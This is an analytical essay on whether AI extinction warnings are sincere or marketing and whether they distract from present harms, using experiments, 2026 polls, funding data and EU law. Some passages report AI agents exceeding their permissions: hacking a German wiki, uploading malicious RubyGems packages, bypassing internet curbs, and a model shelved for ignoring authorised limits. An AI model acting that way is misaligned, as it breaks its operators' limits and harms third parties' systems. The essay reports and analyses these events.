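People with very different politics make similar charges. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*. *Regulatory capture* here means scaring politicians into passing rules that established companies can afford to follow and their smaller rivals can't. Sam Altman has accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", although he signed the extinction statement himself. Both men also have commercial interests, since Altman sells a competing product and Sacks invests in technology companies.

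Sacks and Newport describe strategies aimed at different audiences, and the two could easily conflict. To impress investors, a company has to convince them that its models are extremely powerful and that it will be free to sell them, while to capture regulators it has to frighten politicians enough that they pass strict laws. A politician who is too frightened may propose a ban, as Sanders did, which would be very bad for investors. A clever company might still manage to cause the right amount of fear in both groups, but it would be taking a big risk.

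### Sincere people and their employers

Coxon's resignation was the hardest case for critics who dismiss such warnings as marketing. He wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and The Nation remarks that nobody has clearly explained how an employee markets a company by denouncing it as he resigns. That same September, two more researchers left Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and issued similar warnings.

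Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, so he has more to gain from its success. But he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to find one. Companies that use fear to sell things usually claim to have the solution, because admitting that they don't would hurt sales.

The break-ins also fit poorly with the marketing theory, since a company that wanted people to fear its products would have had reason to publicize them. According to The Nation, many came out only because outside investigators exposed them. Reuters was first to report that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German wiki. Other researchers found that the agents had attacked RubyGems, a code repository used throughout the industry, and uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been there but insisted that their actions were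 "benign".

In WIRED, Gebru uses the example of autonomous weapons. Alex Turner says he left Google DeepMind over such weapons, and he still ranks extinction as the greater danger. He is only one person, but his case shows that fear of extinction doesn't have to distract someone from autonomous weapons.

Prospect argues that technology companies have spent years promoting the myth of brilliant men who create machines no one else can understand, and have been so successful that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". This is a better reply to people like Coxon than calling them liars. On this view, he can be entirely sincere and still be useful to the industry, because people who hear him come away thinking that its products are astonishingly powerful.

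*The Psychology of AI Doom* suggests how people might come to believe their own warnings. Someone makes a mild remark about the dangers of AI, gets attention and praise, and says something more alarming next time. Giving warnings also lets people play the saviour, or helps them sell services to companies that have to comply with new laws. This is a more serious debunking argument than the accusation of lying, because it applies to honest people and these incentives would work in much the same way if there were no danger.

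But doubters benefit from attention as well. Marcus, Bender and Hanna have published books on AI hype, and Gebru has a new memoir and a prize. This doesn't show that they are insincere or that they would say the same things regardless of the evidence. If praise makes people exaggerate, it should affect both sides, and we have no measurements of which side it affects more.

Prospect's argument is also narrower than the original claim. If people in the industry believe their warnings, the warnings are not a sales trick, and critics can say only that they benefit the industry. Prospect says the real issue is the framing of the debate, not the probabilities, so its argument does not help readers judge whether Hubinger's 10 per cent is anywhere near right.

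### Pauses, a shelved model and warnings from outside

What companies give up is better evidence of their beliefs than what they say. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). In September one of its agents got round restrictions on its internet access. The company then announced a broader pause, which covered other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). Days later Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

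These decisions cost money, because expensive computers do less useful work during a pause and competitors get time to catch up. A company that only wanted to look dangerous could have published a frightening report and kept training.

The reported reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also counts against the marketing theory. The model reportedly didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, and few customers want an assistant that ignores its instructions. Anthropic gave a more flattering reason for holding back Mythos in April, saying the model was too good at finding security flaws. Customers may be impressed by software described that way.

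Still, the pauses are much better evidence that OpenAI feared another break-in than that it feared extinction. Any company whose products had just attacked other people's computers would have to worry about lawsuits and angry customers, whatever it believed about superintelligence. Two weeks is also a short time, and OpenAI began releasing an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, between the two pauses.

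Gebru instead told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been stepping up the rhetoric because they wanted defence contracts and were about to sell shares to the public in initial public offerings (IPOs). The Nation had reported in September that Anthropic's IPO might value it at $2 trillion and OpenAI's at $1 trillion. But Gebru added that the companies were now using the danger "as an excuse not to IPO". If talk of danger both helps a company sell shares and gives it an excuse not to, it is hard to see what the company could do that would count against her theory. She could fix this by saying what the companies are using the excuse to hide. If they are hiding weak finances, for example, their accounts should eventually show it.

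Warnings from people outside the companies avoid most of these difficulties. Phillips mentions independent academics, whistleblowers, Britain's AI Security Institute and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. Bailey gains nothing if people are impressed by a chatbot. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely.

The outsiders are warning about different things, though. Bailey was talking about risks to the banking system, and the Institute works largely on cyberattacks and other severe risks. Phillips is careful to say that one can doubt extinction and still think advanced AI is far more dangerous than the critics allow. Bailey's warning is a good reason to protect the banks, but it would be a mistake to count him among those who expect human extinction.

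Outsiders can also have interests. A government institute that studies dangerous AI would have trouble defending its budget if AI turned out to be harmless, and an academic may want media attention. These incentives are weaker than the one created by a trillion-dollar share sale, and they don't all favor the same conclusion, so outside warnings should usually count for more than a company's. They count for less if the outsiders are relying on what the company told them.

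Phillips admits that history favours the sceptics. People predicted disaster from overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug, swarms of tiny robots and black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, and many of the investors now excited about AI were recently excited about cryptocurrency. Phillips replies that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, there really was a wolf. That is true, but the boy's earlier alarms were false. The poor record of past warnings is a reason to start with a low estimate, like the 2 per cent above, and then look at the evidence about AI.

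### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most direct test of the marketing theory would be executives' private messages, which lawsuits sometimes bring to light. If executives tell the public that AI might kill everyone but tell one another that this is nonsense, the critics are right about them. If they sound just as frightened in private, the critics are wrong to accuse them of lying, though Prospect's argument about sincere believers would still apply.

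Researchers could also compare the dates of all the main companies' public warnings with those of funding rounds, product launches and alarming test results. Companies should issue more warnings before raising money if the warnings are marketing, and more after alarming test results if they are honestly worried. Since a new model often brings both money and alarming results, the researchers would need to compare the companies with academics who have the same information but nothing to sell.

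The laws that companies support are also evidence of their motives. A company trying to capture its regulators will favour rules that burden its smaller rivals more than itself, while one that fears extinction should accept rules that hurt its own business, including limits on its most advanced models. Amodei's September essay is weak evidence by this standard. He warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within a year, but The Nation observes that most of his proposals were voluntary and that he was vague about government regulation. Anthropic would be more convincing if it supported a binding limit that it expected to cost it billions.

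A survey of AI researchers could test the ideological theory by asking how likely they think a catastrophe is and, separately, whether they want a posthuman future. If researchers who reject that future are much less worried than equally knowledgeable colleagues who want it, ideology probably has something to do with the worry. The worry could instead lead to the ideology, because frightened people may join movements that take their fear seriously. Surveying the same people when they begin their doctorates and again several years later would help to show which came first.

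Even perfect results from all these studies would only show how much weight to give the warnings. In September, Nathan Robinson, a left-wing magazine publisher whom Phillips quotes, asked the more useful question of how AI would kill everyone on earth. Researchers have suggested that it might hack nuclear weapons systems, develop deadly viruses or shut down the infrastructure that people need to survive. Virologists and engineers can examine each of these scenarios without knowing anything about Silicon Valley's social scene. They can ask which steps a system would have to take without human help, which of those steps current models can already manage, and where someone could stop it.

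## Whether talk of extinction lowers public concern about present harms

Warnings of extinction could do harm even if they are sincere. Someone who keeps hearing that AI may kill everyone might stop worrying about wrongful arrests and fake sexual images, and politicians have little reason to act on harms that no longer worry voters. Critics have mostly made this distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, without explaining how the distraction works.

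Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, pieced together a formal version from what several critics have said:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
   - It lets AI companies frame that discussion around future risks.
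   - It leads politicians to concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today.
3. So talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with that harm.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims behind the argument are "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. But their reasoning is easy to check, and much of it is sensible. They accept that investment in generative AI soared after 2022, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. They also note that executives in the tobacco and energy industries dominated policy debates too, usually by playing risks down.

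They dispute the second premise, arguing that one cause can gain attention and resources without another losing them. A threat as large as extinction may lead people to examine many ways AI could go wrong, including some that hurt people now. Their evidence is largely policy and funding data that Grunewald collected in 2023. They concede that there may be some distraction. For example, someone worried about bias might want companies to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that would achieve very little.

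None of the four effects is a fall in public concern. A critic could accept that voters care about bias as much as ever and still complain that ministers listen to the wrong people. Hanna and Bender made a similar complaint in Scientific American, writing that research from company laboratories can "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Studies of public concern therefore test only part of what the critics claim, although it is the part most people mean when they call talk of extinction a distraction.

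### Shares and amounts

Suppose a country's newspapers print 100 pages a month about the dangers of AI, and 10 per cent of that coverage is about extinction. Present harms get the other 90 pages. Then a wave of warnings increases the total to 150 pages and extinction's share to 30 per cent. The amount left for present harms is:

total coverage × (1 − extinction's share) = 150 × 0.7 = 105 pages

The share of pages given to present harms has fallen from 90 to 70 per cent, but they get 15 more pages than before. A critic who looks only at the share will conclude that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, even though coverage of them has grown. The number of pages seems the better measure, because a reporter investigating false benefit debts needs space for the story, however much the newspaper prints about other subjects.

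Present harms don't always end up with more pages. If extinction takes up 30 per cent of the pages, the total has to reach about 129 for present harms to get back to 90. If the total reaches only 120, present harms get 84.

The reason the total grew also matters. Coverage might have reached 150 pages without any warnings, because so many people had started using chatbots. With extinction still at 10 per cent, present harms would then have received 135 pages, 30 more than they got with the warnings. So even if attention to present harms has risen since people began to talk about extinction, it might have risen more without that talk.

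The supply of some kinds of attention is nearly fixed. A front page has room for only a few stories, and a parliamentary hearing has limited time. Worry is less obviously limited in this way. A mother who worries that AI will kill her son can also worry about the software that marks his exams.

### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence on worry comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. They preregistered their hypotheses for each experiment before collecting any data. Study 1, in February, recruited 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, recruited 4,800 Americans.

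Some participants saw five headlines about existential threats, each with the opening text of its story. Others saw five about immediate risks or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated several possible outcomes. For *capability*, they judged how likely AI was to cause, or be able to cause, a given problem. For *likelihood*, they judged whether the problem would happen within ten years, and for *impact*, how significant it would be if it did. Study 1 measured capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those separately in Study 2 and asked all three questions in Study 3.

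The table shows how the extinction headlines affected these ratings. A *p* value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance, so the table gives the *p* values they adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
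|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
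| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. Distracting people from immediate risks would have lowered their ratings of those risks, but six of the seven estimates were increases. Most of these increases are small enough to be due to chance. The only one that clearly isn't, an increase of 0.18 in Study 1, suggests that reading about extinction made people slightly more concerned about immediate harms.

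The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which deserves more attention than the paper's confident title suggests. It missed the threshold by a thousandth, and only after the adjustment. It is also what we would expect if one version of the distraction argument were right. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues write in *Beyond the robot apocalypse* that misinformation and threats to privacy "look inconsequential when stacked up against human annihilation". Someone who has just read five headlines about annihilation might well rate the impact of misinformation lower without thinking it less likely.

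Study 3 was a better test because it had more participants and each rated every statement, while those in Study 2 rated only one of each kind. It found a rise of 0.11. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 per cent range from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.40, so a fall as big as Study 2's looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible. However, half the people in Study 2 were British and Study 3 recruited only Americans, so it couldn't have detected whether such headlines affect British readers differently. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so anyone can check whether Study 2's fall came mainly from the British half.

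Participants generally considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Few people would say on reflection that biased software is as bad as extinction. Participants may have given a high score to anything very bad, which left little room to rate extinction higher. If so, impact is the hardest measure to interpret, and it is the only one on which distraction seemed to appear.

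### What five headlines can't show

By the time of the first experiment, everyone in the control group had lived through 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines after a year of similar ones. If that year's coverage had already made people less concerned about present harms, it would have affected every group, and comparing the groups wouldn't reveal it.

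The extinction headlines that participants read also didn't replace stories they would otherwise have seen, such as ones about deepfakes. A newspaper editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave something else off. The critics' complaint is largely about choices like this by editors and legislators, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study.

Ratings also can't show how people would choose between causes, since a participant can give every danger a ten. Participants in the first two studies did rank outcomes by impact, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. A more demanding experiment would run for several months. Stories about extinction would replace some of the stories about present harms in one group's news feed and be added to the feed of another group. At the end, everyone would divide $100 among charities working on different problems.

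Three large experiments mostly found that hearing about extinction does not make people care less about bias, and critics who claim it does now have to explain those results. In Hou and colleagues' experiment on the language of AI, people who read articles about catastrophe also thought worse of AI's effect on society afterwards. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for criticizing AI hype, responded to Hoes and Gilardi's paper by saying that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the paper was not the reason.

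### Which messages move people

Campaigners who want the public to demand regulation have tested whether talk of extinction is a good way to get its attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

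Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Some of the other results depended heavily on wording. The average for mental health was lower because people disliked one message in particular, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

Trippenbach and colleagues believe that AI could cause human extinction, so they presumably weren't hoping to find that people consider a message about extinction less compelling than one about jobs. The result is also some evidence against the distraction argument, because the less compelling message seems unlikely to make people forget about jobs. But the survey only ranked messages, and everyone saw a mixture of themes, so it can't show whether reading about extinction weakened the message about jobs.

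A compelling message doesn't always lead people to act, either. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of AI's effect on those jobs as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Data on internet searches suggest that present harms can do more than extinction to interest people in regulation. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the extinction statement, and hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots. The timing doesn't prove that the stories caused the searches, but it fits the psychological finding that people respond more strongly to one identifiable victim than to many hypothetical ones.

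Trippenbach and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children, and to use the resulting pressure to get laws passed that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If campaigners take this advice, people who fear extinction will spend their time and money publicising present harms, though some critics may find it cynical to use a grieving family's story for another purpose.

### Polls from 2026

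The message test took place before the break-ins of summer 2026 and before Coxon's resignation, after which warnings of extinction were hard to avoid. If such warnings displace other worries, polls from that year should show fear of extinction rising and concern about present harms falling.

Fear of extinction from AI was widespread. *Politico* polled 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

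In the same Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent were more worried about AI agents doing harm by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order from a separate poll in mid-September. Quinnipiac also found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since March.

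In June, 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). In September, AP-NORC's *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (2026) reported that concern about AI's effects on the environment had also grown. About two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about these effects, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

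In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that about eight in ten people wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), had both worries. He said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up a film in which robots kill everyone.

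One earlier result looks more like distraction. When YouGov repeated questions from March 2025, more people were concerned that AI would end the human race, but fewer expected it to cut the number of jobs in their own industry. However, the share who were very concerned about particular effects of AI rose slightly in the same polling, and expecting job losses in one's own industry isn't quite the same as being concerned about them.

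Comparisons between polls are less reliable because wording affects the results so much. In another 2026 survey, YouGov found 41 per cent concerned that a technology *will* end the human race. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could potentially* threaten human survival, the figure was 73 per cent. About twice as many of YouGov's respondents were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation (84 per cent) and privacy (83 per cent) as about human extinction.

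The polls show little sign that fear of extinction has replaced other fears. They can't rule out that concern about present harms would have risen faster without the warnings, just as newspapers might have given those harms 135 pages rather than 105. Quinnipiac's flat result between March and September could mean that the warnings held concern down, but it fits equally well with most people having already made up their minds about AI in daily life.

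### *Nature*'s editors and "big bang, low bar"

Calling something a distraction also implies that it deserves less attention than it gets. A fire in an office stops people from working, but nobody would call it a distraction.

*Nature*'s editors clearly thought extinction was getting more attention than it deserved. They ended their June 2023 editorial by saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asking for serious discussion of "actual risks". The word "actual" implies that extinction isn't a real risk, which is the point in dispute.

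Huw Price, in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), replied that this gets risk management backwards, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price is a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is not neutral either.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned NASA that cold weather might make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than one launch in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Since extinction would kill eight billion people, Price wants a far stricter standard for AI. He suggests, as a very rough upper limit, the risk we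 accept from commercial flights, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million.

The two sides therefore have different burdens of proof. People who want the danger taken seriously need only show a reasonable chance that it is real, while those who want to set it aside have to show that the chance is minute. Price compares this to a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove more than the defence because convicting an innocent person is so bad. He says *Nature*'s editors can't possibly have had the expertise to meet their burden, particularly when leading scientists such as Stuart Russell disagree with them.

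An obvious objection is that anyone could then stop anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets a man's wallet by promising him an absurdly large reward. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection, but Price's argument then relies on experts' estimates, which Bender and Hanna dismiss as fantasy.

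The comparison with flying is also hard to apply, because one accident in 10 million flights is a rate per flight and it is unclear what would count as a flight for AI. It could be a year, a new model or the whole project of building AGI, and one in 10 million means something very different in each case.

Price's argument works well against a headline that says to stop talking about doomsday. It doesn't show how much attention a small chance of extinction should get, so it wouldn't refute a more modest editorial that argued for giving it less. Price wants people to work on extinction risk and present harms together, as do Brauner and Chan in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023).

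Some people who fear extinction go further and claim that worries about AI usually strengthen one another. Some remedies also overlap. For example, a regulator with the power to inspect a company's models could check them for racial bias as well as dangerous abilities.

Raising concerns about extinction and present harms together works less well in politics. If a senator proposes a bill against biased benefits software and also warns that AI may kill everyone, her opponents can attack whichever claim sounds less plausible and ignore the other. The warning could then hurt the bill without making anyone care less about the biased software.

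### Starting with the people harmed now

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed case for starting with present harms. It opens with a Buddhist tale about a hare that hears a fruit fall and decides the world is ending. The other animals run with it, and the stampede would have drowned them all in the sea if a lion hadn't stopped them.

Much of Jecker and colleagues' case is about who decides what matters. They argue that people who earn money from AI have a conflict of interest when they lead debates about its ethics, and that neither the technology industry nor the effective altruism movement is diverse enough to represent all of humanity. They think this affects which problems get noticed. They cite a 2018 estimate that an average American household could produce a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where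 about 90 per cent of people had no internet access, produced none. Systems trained on such data may serve Mozambicans badly, and few people in the industry are likely to notice.

They also argue that our response to AI should be proportionate to our response to other threats. It seems inconsistent to halt AI for fear of extinction while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. This argument depends on those threats being at least as likely as AI to endanger humanity, which they assume without giving estimates. Even if they are right, governments could remove the inconsistency by doing more about nuclear weapons instead of less about AI.

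They also argue that no one is wronged by never existing. That may be a good reply to a longtermist concerned mainly with future generations, but not to someone who fears for people alive today.

Still, Jecker and colleagues are closer to Price than to *Nature*'s editors. They want a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other problems. The remaining disagreement is about where to start. Jecker and colleagues would first listen to the communities that experience AI's harms directly.

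### How likely a catastrophe has to be

Suppose a parliamentary committee has one spare hour. If it spends the hour on present harms, it will do as much good as saving eight lives. If it spends the hour on extinction, it will reduce the risk by a millionth of its current size. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved by the hour on extinction is:

probability of extinction × 8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = probability of extinction × 8,000

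The hour spent on extinction saves 800 lives on average if the probability is Hubinger's 10 per cent, but less than a hundredth of a life if it is one in a million. The two uses of the hour are equally good at 0.1 per cent.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured how headlines affect people's worries, not which worries are justified, so they can't settle whether a hearing on extinction is a distraction. A committee member who thinks the chance of extinction is well above 0.1 per cent can accept that the hearing takes time from present harms and still deny that it is a distraction. One who agrees with Gebru that machine gods don't exist will call it a waste of time, even if voters remain just as worried about bias as before.

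The invented figure of one-millionth matters as much as the probability. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is quite likely, but that no hearing could affect it, should still spend the hour on present harms. The choice also depends on values. If the committee follows Jecker and colleagues in giving special attention to disadvantaged groups, it might count the good done by the hour on present harms ten times over, as 80 lives instead of eight. The break-even probability then rises to 1 per cent. A member who puts the chance of extinction at half a per cent would switch from the hearing on extinction to the one on present harms, even though her view of AI had not changed.

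## Whether laws, money and research have shifted away from present harms

Institutions have limited time, money and staff. Warnings of extinction could therefore lead them to hold fewer hearings, award fewer grants or carry out fewer inspections for people suffering present harms, even if the public remains as concerned about those harms as ever.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes three competing *sociotechnical imaginaries* of AI, meaning pictures of the future that shape what institutions discuss, fund and regulate. People worried about existential risk want technical research on alignment and worldwide containment. Accelerationists think AI will transform civilisation and that regulation threatens innovation and national advantage. Critical scholars want governments to deal with surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias. If institutions now give less attention to present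 harms, the accelerationists could be responsible rather than the people who warn of extinction.

### Agendas and staff

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that governments have overlooked harms that researchers had already documented. They reviewed 167 papers about the large models behind chatbots and sorted the harms into 14 categories. They say the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process both gave priority to speculative catastrophes, which left a "visibility gap" between the harms people suffer and the ones officials discuss.

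The review is good evidence that researchers knew about the harms, but Domínguez Hernández and colleagues didn't count what officials talked about. The summit's programme gives their claim some support. Of its four roundtables on risk, three covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said they didn't mean to play down bias or job losses, which they thought existing international and national processes could handle better. That is a fair division of work if the bodies running those processes have enough staff.

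People who fear a loss of control made the opposite complaint that autumn. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) said that governance initiatives "barely address autonomous systems". Both complaints could be right, since governments may have done too little about either problem.

Britain later narrowed the work of one public body, as critics had feared. In 2023 the government committed £100 million to a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 it renamed this the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A public body with scarce technical staff had thus set aside bias, one of the main present harms. But the government cited national security and crime as its reasons, and it gave the institute a team to study criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child abuse. Some of the attention taken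 from people harmed by biased software therefore went to people already harmed by AI in other ways.

### Grunewald's evidence from 2023

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and placed himself closer to the people who fear extinction, noticed that both sides were making confident claims about whether that fear distracts from present harms without checking any data. He looked at five kinds of evidence: policy, internet searches, Twitter followers, funding and a comparison with environmentalism.

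On policy, his main example was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which came after that spring's extinction warnings but still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". This evidence is weaker now, because Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. But the revocation also removed the order's reporting duties for developers of the most powerful models, so fear of extinction is unlikely to have motivated it.

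Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 critics, organisations and present harms, allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten of the 14, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Interest in existential risk seemed to increase searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and to reduce searches for copyright and, very slightly, AI ethics.

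These estimates assume that only general interest in AI influenced both kinds of search, which is unlikely. A news story about a quarrel between Gebru and Hinton, for example, would lead people to search for both of them. Grunewald called this weak evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues later found that hardly anyone searches for "AI extinction", which makes it less likely that such searches crowd out others.

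Critics of the industry also gained Twitter followers faster during the warnings, with sudden jumps for Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan. Gebru's award and her many interviews in 2026 suggest that the critics still have an audience. Having an audience doesn't necessarily give them influence, since an official can follow Bender on social media without ever inviting her to a meeting.

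People who reject the distraction argument, as Grunewald did, often say that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from habitat loss. Grunewald suspected that this was because hardly anyone cares only about local environmental damage, and that those few do complain that climate change takes all the attention. If he was right, the comparison gives his opponents a precedent for one concern displacing another, though he had no figures for it.

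Grunewald thought his data gave some reason to believe that extinction warnings had not so far taken attention or resources away from present harms. He added that the two sides would do better to argue about how large the risks are.

### Money for the two causes

Grunewald's funding data came from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major supporters of AI ethics groups. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's grants to Gebru's institute, DAIR, also rose, from about $333,000 a year to $550,000.

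DAIR's total income is less clear. In 2021 MacArthur gave it $1 million over two years, and Grunewald's table lists no renewal. If MacArthur did stop, Ford's increase would have made up only part of the loss. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but didn't say over how many years.

Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided to give much of this money before the warnings. Grunewald also gave no total for work on existential risk, so his figures can't show which cause gets more. They show that some ethics groups kept their funders, but not what those groups would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

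A proper comparison of spending would first have to define what counts as work on present harms. An AI company might pay engineers to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon and from insulting users, and record all their salaries as safety spending. The British institute's £100 million is similarly hard to classify, because a test of whether a model can break into a company's network is useful both to people who fear extinction and to the company.

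According to Bristow and colleagues, critics also complain that the alignment community has been better at recruiting students and getting sympathisers into influential positions. A talented graduate can take only one full-time job, so displacement is more plausible in recruitment than in public opinion. Universities could check by asking students who went into alignment what they would otherwise have done. The AI ethics community lost little if most would have gone into finance, but a lot if they would have audited welfare software.

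### Recent law by the harm it addresses

The European Union has the most detailed law on AI, which it amended in 2026 with a package called the Digital Omnibus. Most dates for the European measures in this table come from The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Measure | Harms | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans on social scoring, mass scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition at work or school | Present | In force since February 2025 |
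| EU duties for providers of general-purpose models | Both | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU duties to disclose deepfakes and tell people when they are using AI | Present | In force since August 2026 |
| EU duties for AI in hiring, credit, education, policing and migration | Present | Delayed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| EU duties for AI in products such as medical devices and toys | Present | Delayed to August 2028 |
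| EU ban on AI tools that make intimate images without consent | Present | In force since December 2026 |
| Biden's executive order | Both | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Catastrophic | Vetoed in 2024 |

Most of these measures deal with present harms, but counting them is misleading because they differ so much in scope. The first delayed entry alone covers software that may decide whether someone gets a job, a loan or a place at university. These systems, which the Act classifies as "high-risk", are the ones that affected communities complain about most.

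The rules for general-purpose models also cover more than catastrophe. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. That summary could help a novelist find out whether a company used her books. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks.

The timing still looks bad. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power, on schedule, to fine providers of general-purpose models, which helps officials worried about runaway models. The high-risk duties, which would protect people rejected by hiring software, were due to begin the same month but were delayed by 16 months.

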